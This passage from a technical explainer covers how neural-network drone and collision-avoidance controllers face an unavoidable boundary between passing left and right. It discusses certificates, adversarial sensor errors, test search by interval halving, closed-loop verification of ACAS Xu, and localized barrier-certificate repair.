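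Murillo-González and Poveda point out that an attacker can even make an unstable, unwanted resting point stable. If the attacker sets e = −2y, the drone's sideways speed becomes −2y, so it returns to the centre line instead of drifting away. An attacker who can shift the reading by up to 1 cm can do this whenever the drone is within 0.5 cm of the line.

They also show how to bound a camera network's own errors. If the error at a training position is at most e₀ and changes by at most L per metre, then at a distance d from that position it is at most

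e₀ + Ld.

Suppose the error is at most 1 cm at training positions 5 cm apart, and L is 0.2. The drone is never more than 2.5 cm from a training position, so the error is at most 1.5 cm. That is a good position estimate, but at 20 readings per second, errors of just over 0.8 cm are enough to trap a memoryless drone on the centre line. The bound also doesn't apply if an attacker alters the camera images.

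Such alterations can be very small. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixel values, and the weights are equal in size but differ in sign. Random changes to the pixels mostly cancel. An attacker who knows the weights can change every pixel in the direction that lowers the score, which has about 100 times the effect of typical random changes of the same size. Good results in tests with random noise are therefore weak evidence of resistance to attack.

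Researchers have used gradients in this way since the 2010s to mislead image classifiers and learned control policies. Many of these attacks exploit boundaries that should not be there. A stop sign with a few altered pixels is still a stop sign, and a better classifier would still label it as one. But even a perfect policy must have a boundary between passing left and passing right if it uses both sides.

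Memory makes the drone's choice harder to change. Suppose the drone uses the 0.2 m margin from earlier, starts on the centre line and chooses right. After one second it is 0.33 m to the right, and the attacker then needs an error of more than 0.53 m to change its choice.

### Why no certificate covers the boundary

Some methods can prove that small errors leave a network's decision unchanged. A *certificate* of radius r at an input x guarantees the same output for every input within distance r of x.

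One method uses the Lipschitz constant of the difference between the scores. If this constant is L and the score for "right" exceeds the score for "left" by m, the choice cannot change within a distance of m/L. With the scores y and −y from earlier, the difference is 2y, so L is 2. A drone 5 cm from the centre line has m = 10 cm and therefore a certified radius of 5 cm.

*Randomised smoothing* adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input and takes the majority decision. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a share p of the copies give the majority decision, the radius for a choice between two options is σΦ⁻¹(p). With σ = 10 cm and the drone at 5 cm, 69% of the copies give that decision, so the radius is again 5 cm.

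No method can certify a larger radius for this policy, because the switching boundary is 5 cm away. In general, a certificate of radius r cannot hold within r of a boundary between different outputs. If an engineer requires a radius of 10 cm, every start within 10 cm of the centre line fails, and those starts make up 5% of the corridor.

A better policy cannot remove this strip if it still uses both sides. If every position in the corridor had a certificate with a positive radius, the choice of side would be constant near each position. It would then never change from one end of the corridor to the other, so the drone would always pass on the same side.

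The problem does not arise when categories are well separated. Suppose any two real inputs from different categories are more than 2r apart. Then a classifier that assigns each input the category of the nearest real input has a certificate of radius r at every real input. An altered input within r of its original is more than r from every real input of another category, so the classifier still assigns it the correct category. The classifier still has boundaries, but they lie where no real inputs occur.

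The drone's positions leave no such empty space. The drone can be 1 mm to the left or right of the line, and the camera images from these two positions are almost identical. A designer can sometimes create the separation by limiting where drones start. If they take off only from pads at −1.5 m and +1.5 m, the policy can have a certified radius of almost 1.5 m at each pad.

### Different actions with the same outcome

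The drone is safe as long as it avoids the tree, whichever side it chooses. A certificate for the outcome would guarantee that no error up to a given size causes a collision, even if the error changes the drone's choice.

Suppose the drone reads its position once, with error e, and aims to pass 1 m from the centre line on the side where it appears to be. It sets its speed from the same reading, so it arrives at 1 − e on the right or −1 − e on the left. Either way, it clears the tree if the error is less than 40 cm. This is true wherever it starts, even exactly on the centre line, where any error can change which side it chooses.

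A smooth policy, by contrast, responds consistently to tiny errors. On the earlier ramp from −1 to +1 m with a slope of 100, an error of 0.1 mm changes the aim point by at most 1 cm. But the policy steers a drone on the centre line into the tree even with a perfect reading. The table shows the smallest error that causes a collision.

| Distance from the centre line | Policy that jumps | Smooth ramp |
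|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 cm | none needed |
| 5 cm | 40 cm | 4.4 cm |
| 50 cm | 40 cm | 40 cm |

A requirement that similar inputs produce similar commands would favour the ramp and reject the safer policy. Penalties on steepness have the same bias.

The argument for judging outcomes depends on both options being open. With one second left, the speed-limited drone can pass on either side only if it is within 20 cm of the centre line, so a reading must be wrong by at least 20 cm to make it choose a side that is already closed. That tolerance falls to zero a quarter of a second later. The drone should therefore choose early and keep to its choice, because even if it can pass safely after one wrong reading, it may not after a series of them.

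Constant actions are still useful when others have to predict them. Another pilot who has seen the drone turn right may rely on it to keep turning right.

A certificate for the outcome is also harder to obtain. An engineer can certify a choice by analysing only the policy, but certifying that no collision occurs also requires a model of the drone, the wind and anything else that moves. Both kinds of certificate usually cover small measurement errors, such as a position that is off by a few centimetres. A tolerance for position errors does not cover a missed detection, where the tree's detection score falls below the threshold and the planner receives a scene without a tree.

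## Testing for the unsafe band

A policy with an unsafe band can pass a long series of random tests. A drone that steers away from the centre line at k = 2 per second crashes if it starts in a band 3 mm wide, or 0.074% of the 4 m corridor. Testers who pick 1,000 starts at random have a 48% chance of seeing no crash, and they need about 4,000 flights for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A million encounters with trees would produce about 740 crashes. A steeper policy is safer, but its failures are harder to find. At k = 3 the band is 0.15 mm wide, and testers need about 81,000 flights for the same 95% chance.

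*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) combines two tests for automated cars. In the first, the tester sets up a specific scenario and records whether a dangerous event occurs. For the drone, such a test would reveal the band only if a scenario happened to start within 1.5 mm of the centre line. The second runs the car through very many simulated traffic episodes and measures how often dangerous events occur. This would reveal the drone's crashes, but only after thousands of flights.

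Other methods search for dangerous scenarios, often by following a measure such as the smallest distance to an obstacle. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) points out that these searches are approximate and can miss the most critical scenarios. For example, suppose the drone's aim point rises from −1 to +1 m as its start moves from 1 mm on one side of the centre line to 1 mm on the other. From every start outside that band, the drone passes at least 1 m from the trunk's centre, so the distances measured on those flights don't show that a nearby start leads to a crash.

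### Halving the interval

The side on which the drone passes is a better guide. Zou and colleagues found their failures by varying the start in small steps, but a search that repeatedly halves an interval is faster:

1. Find one start from which the drone passes on the left and one from which it passes on the right.
2. Fly from the midpoint between them.
3. If the drone crashes, stop. Otherwise, replace the end that led to the same side with the midpoint, and return to step 2.

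The two ends of the interval always lead to opposite sides, so under a continuous policy a band of crashes lies between them, and the interval cannot become narrower than that band. A 4 m interval would shrink to 3.9 mm after ten safe midpoints and 2 mm after eleven. If the band is 3 mm wide, at least one of the first eleven midpoints must lead to a crash.

In the idealised example, the first midpoint is the centre line, so the search ends at once. A trained network's boundary will usually be somewhere else. If it is 37 cm to the right, the search tries 0, 1, 0.5, 0.25 m and so on, and reaches the band at the tenth midpoint. A band a thousand times narrower would need only about ten more flights.

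If the interval keeps shrinking without a crash, the policy either jumps or is extremely steep. After 20 safe midpoints, two starts 4 micrometres apart lead to opposite sides. The tester can then compare the commands when the two flights separate. If the commands still differ by 0.67 m/s however close the starts are, the policy jumps.

The guarantee holds only if the same start always gives the same result, which is easiest to arrange in a simulator. If the policy uses random numbers, the tester must reuse the same ones in every flight, because each set of random numbers has its own band. The guarantee also requires that left, right and crash be the only possible outcomes. If a drone can fly over a balloon, its path may change gradually from passing on the left to passing above to passing on the right as the start changes, without a crash.

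The search also finds only one band. If the policy switches sides three times across the corridor, the search finds one of the three boundaries. If the drone passes on the right from both ends, the search cannot begin, even if it passes on the left from some starts in between. Starting with a coarse grid makes missing a band less likely. The tester can fly from 41 starts 10 cm apart and then search between any neighbours that lead to opposite sides, which takes at most six more flights per pair. With one boundary, the total is at most 47 flights instead of 4,000.

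*Make Full Use of Testing Information* (2025) applies a related idea to driving scenarios with several parameters. It divides the scenarios into regions and gives extra weight to regions that contain both safe and hazardous results. It drops this extra weight at random moments to avoid testing the same region too often. The method traces the edge of a dangerous area well once it has found a failure there. But a region around the drone's boundary could contain hundreds of safe flights and no crash, so it would receive no extra weight. Recording which side the drone passes on in each flight would identify that region before the first crash.

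### Searching between camera images

If the policy's input is a camera image, the tester needs a realistic path from one image to the other. Averaging two photographs pixel by pixel produces two half-transparent trees, which no camera would record. If the policy steers straight ahead on such an image, that is not evidence that it would do so in flight.

In a simulator, the tester can repeatedly halve the distance between two camera positions and generate a new image at each midpoint. Simulated images differ somewhat from real ones, so the boundary may be in a different place outdoors. Finding the boundary with a real drone is harder, because the tester would have to place the drone to within a few millimetres while light and wind change between flights.

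*Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2022) replaces the camera with a network trained to produce an image from the vehicle's state. Joining this network to the controller and a learned model of the vehicle's motion turns the whole closed loop into a single ReLU network, which RPM can analyse exactly. The results hold only as far as the learned images and motion match the real ones.

### Enclosing all possible flights

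No finite number of test flights can rule out an unsafe band between the tested starting positions. Formal verification instead computes how whole sets of states evolve. Suppose the drone updates its command ten times per second with k = 2, so each update multiplies its distance from the centre line by 1.2. Drones that start 10 to 11 cm to the right of the line are 12 to 13.2 cm to the right after one update and 62 to 68 cm after ten. They keep moving outwards, so every starting position in this interval is safe.

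For starts between −1 and +1 cm, the set after 3 seconds extends from −2.4 to +2.4 m and includes the trunk. The verifier then splits the interval and tries again. It can eventually prove that the pieces outside the unsafe band are safe, but it can never prove this for the pieces inside the band, however finely it splits them.

Calculating a network's exact range of outputs usually takes too much compute, so a verifier encloses that range in a larger set. The excess can build up from one step to the next until the set touches the trunk, even though no real flight does. A policy that jumps can also cause a false alarm. Near the boundary it commands either −0.33 or +0.33 m/s, but a single interval containing both also contains zero, which the policy never commands there. The verifier must therefore follow the two commands separately.

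Many tools do *open-loop* verification, which checks only one network output at a time. For the drone, they could prove that the commanded sideways speed is always at least 0.3 m/s to the left or right. A drone that chatters between left and right meets this condition at every moment and still hits the tree. *Closed-loop* verification also includes the physics and the sequence of commands.

### The aircraft collision-avoidance networks

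The best-known test case is an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises uncrewed aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Engineers calculated the advice in advance and stored it in a large table, then trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in about a thousandth of the space. Once per second, one of these networks scores five options (a strong or weak turn to either side, or no turn), and the system selects the best.

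For years, researchers mostly verified open-loop properties of these networks. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) included 186 such checks with a time limit of 116 seconds each. The original verification runs had taken seconds to days, and some never finished. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) reused the same networks.

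Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined the closed loop. They assumed perfect sensors, aircraft that follow the advice immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They counted it as a failure when the aircraft came within about 150 m of each other horizontally at the same height.

Their method works backwards from the failures:

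1. Divide all the failure states into small sets, 1.27 million in the first attempt.
2. For each set, calculate where the aircraft could have been one second earlier under each possible command.
3. Round these earlier states to a grid and run the networks on them. Keep only the states where the networks really give that command.
4. Repeat until no earlier states remain or the aircraft are more than 18.5 km apart, where an encounter begins.

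If the search reaches the start of an encounter, Bak and Tran replay the encounter without rounding. If the original system then avoids the collision, they refine the grid and search again.

The first attempt usually found a real failure within a minute. In one failure, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path, but the system turned it back into that path. In another, the advice changed from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision. At that moment, the measured angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to +180 degrees, which are the same direction but opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause of the collision.

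The system selects one of five commands and can jump between them, so these failures don't come from averaging left and right. They show that a policy that can jump may still jump at the wrong time.

Bak and Tran also show how much random testing can miss. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters. Each batch contained an average of 17 failures when the aircraft flew at the same height, but only 0.07 when their heights were converging. In the second case, about 93% of batches would contain no failures. In same-height encounters, random testing found no failure in which the system's own aircraft flew faster than 138 m/s, but the backward search found one at 269 m/s.

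When Bak and Tran restricted the aircraft's own speed to 305–366 m/s, they proved in about 32 minutes that the system is safe if it also rounds its inputs in flight. The proof does not cover the original system, in which they again found a failure at speeds between 290 and 305 m/s.

### Later work on these systems

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) studies a related system that advises pilots to climb or descend. The paper starts from an existing proof of which advice is safe in each situation, and checks whether the networks always give advice that the proof allows. If this open-loop check passes, it proves that the closed-loop system is safe for an unlimited time.

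They analysed eight networks, one for each previous piece of advice, with an intruder in level flight. Two were safe, and the other six each had between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of failure. In one example, the network advised a climb and then a descent, which led to a near collision six seconds later. The safety proofs do not cover the advice "clear of conflict", and the two safe networks failed in some cases when the intruder was climbing or descending.

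The same paper describes an airship controller that performed very well on average but was provably unsafe in large parts of its input space. Its failures required unlikely gusts, and only verification revealed them.

Other tools calculate how often a network violates a property. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) bounded this rate to within 0.7 percentage points in an hour for three ACAS Xu networks, while an exact calculation took at least four hours. That margin is almost ten times the share of starts from which our drone crashes. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) mostly obtained tighter bounds than the tool ProbStar, and a branch-and-bound tool timed out on every ACAS Xu case. Both papers check an open-loop property.

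Another approach is to correct the network's known errors. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, ran networks for horizontal and vertical collision avoidance on every entry of the original tables. The best designs reproduced at least 97% of the entries, and a small table stored the original entries for the rest. The combined system agrees with the original tables at every grid point, but this does not prove that the tables' advice is safe.

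It also doesn't cover the space between grid points. Suppose a table holds a safe command for the drone at every centimetre, including a firm right turn on the centre line. If a smooth network outputs zero there, the correction replaces it with the right turn. But 1 mm from the line, the network's own output applies again, and the drone hits the tree. If the program first rounds the position to the nearest centimetre, the correction covers the whole band.

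### Why the boundary is the most expensive place to verify

A verifier can also use a Lipschitz constant to cover the states between grid points, as in the earlier bound on a camera network's errors. If the safety margin has Lipschitz constant L and every state is within a distance η of a grid point, then a margin of at least Lη at every grid point guarantees that the margin is not negative at any state.

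The drone with the ramp from −1 to +1 m has a margin of 0.4 m for most starts near the centre, so η can be no more than 0.4/L. With a slope of L = 100, the grid points can be 8 mm apart, and the corridor needs 500 of them. With a slope of 1,000, it needs 5,000. Even then, the check fails in and next to the unsafe band, where the margin is too small.

The policy is this steep only near the centre line. Elsewhere its slope is at most 1, and grid points 80 cm apart would be enough. A verifier that uses local Lipschitz constants can therefore place most of its grid points near the boundary. With one state variable, the boundary is a single point, so few extra grid points are needed. With more variables, it becomes a line or a surface, and all of it needs a fine grid. A policy ten times as steep then needs about 10 times as many points along the boundary with two state variables, and about 1,000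 times as many with four.

A policy that chooses an option first is easier to verify. The commands for "pass left" and "pass right" are each smooth, so a coarse grid is enough to check them. The verifier must also prove that the policy selects each option only where that option is safe.

### Repairing a certificate for a new obstacle

A proof of safety may no longer hold when a new obstacle appears. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, repair the proof only around that obstacle. Their proof uses a *barrier certificate*, a function B of the state x that meets three conditions:

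- B(x) ≤ 0 at every start.
- B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state.
- B(next state) ≤ λB(x) at every other state, where λ is a constant between 0 and 1.

B therefore starts at or below zero and never rises above it, so the system never reaches an unsafe state. (The sign is the opposite of that of the barrier function h used in safety filters.)

The method places a box around the new obstacle and searches for a second certificate inside it, while keeping the old certificate and policy outside. Whenever the system enters or leaves the box, the certificate value after the crossing must be at most λ times the value before it, using the λ of the region the system is leaving. Multiplying the second certificate by a constant can help meet this condition.

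Lv and colleagues try three stages in turn:

1. Keep an existing policy and adjust only the last layer of the certificate network, which is a linear programming problem.
2. Adjust the policy as well.
3. Retrain both inside the box.

The tests of the method used four small simulated control problems, each with five new obstacles added one after another. The alternative was to retrain the policy and certificate for the whole state space, with a two-hour limit.

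| System | Repair, first obstacle | Repair, later obstacles | Full retraining, first obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 68 s | 14–15 s | 1,516 s |
| B2 | 50 s | 11–54 s | 1,310 s |
| Mountain Car | 322 s | 28–29 s | 1,114 s |
| Pendulum | 932 s | 83–86 s | failed |

The repair succeeded in all 20 cases, while full retraining failed for every obstacle after the first. Lv and colleagues report that their method was 17.3 times as fast as retraining on average, but this average includes only the three cases where retraining succeeded, and the ratios ranged from 3.5 to 26. After five obstacles, the average reward was 16.2% lower than with the original policy.

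The repair also depends on the size of the box. It failed on all four systems when the boxes were built from a margin 40% smaller than the default, and two systems needed local retraining when the margin was 40% larger.

The method checks the conditions at grid points and adds a margin for the states between them. For the third condition, this margin is

C (L_f (1 + L_π) + λ′) η,

where L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of the physics and the policy, λ′ is the constant for the box, and C depends on the certificate. If L_f and λ′ are both 1, raising L_π from 1 to 100 makes the margin 34 times as large. To compensate, the grid must be 34 times as fine, which means about 1,160 times as many points with two state variables.

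Lv and colleagues assume that the system's model and state measurements are exact, although they note that a designer can enlarge the obstacle to allow for known errors. A certificate, like the barrier condition in a safety filter, does not guarantee progress.

The speed-limited drone cannot stop, and no continuous policy is safe from every start in its corridor. If a new tree appears there and the box spans the corridor, all three stages must fail, because each uses a continuous policy inside the box. Separate boxes for the left and right halves might allow the policy to make the necessary jump where the boxes meet. Lv and colleagues' theorem allows several boxes if the system never moves directly from one to another, but they did not test it on a left-or-right choice like this one.
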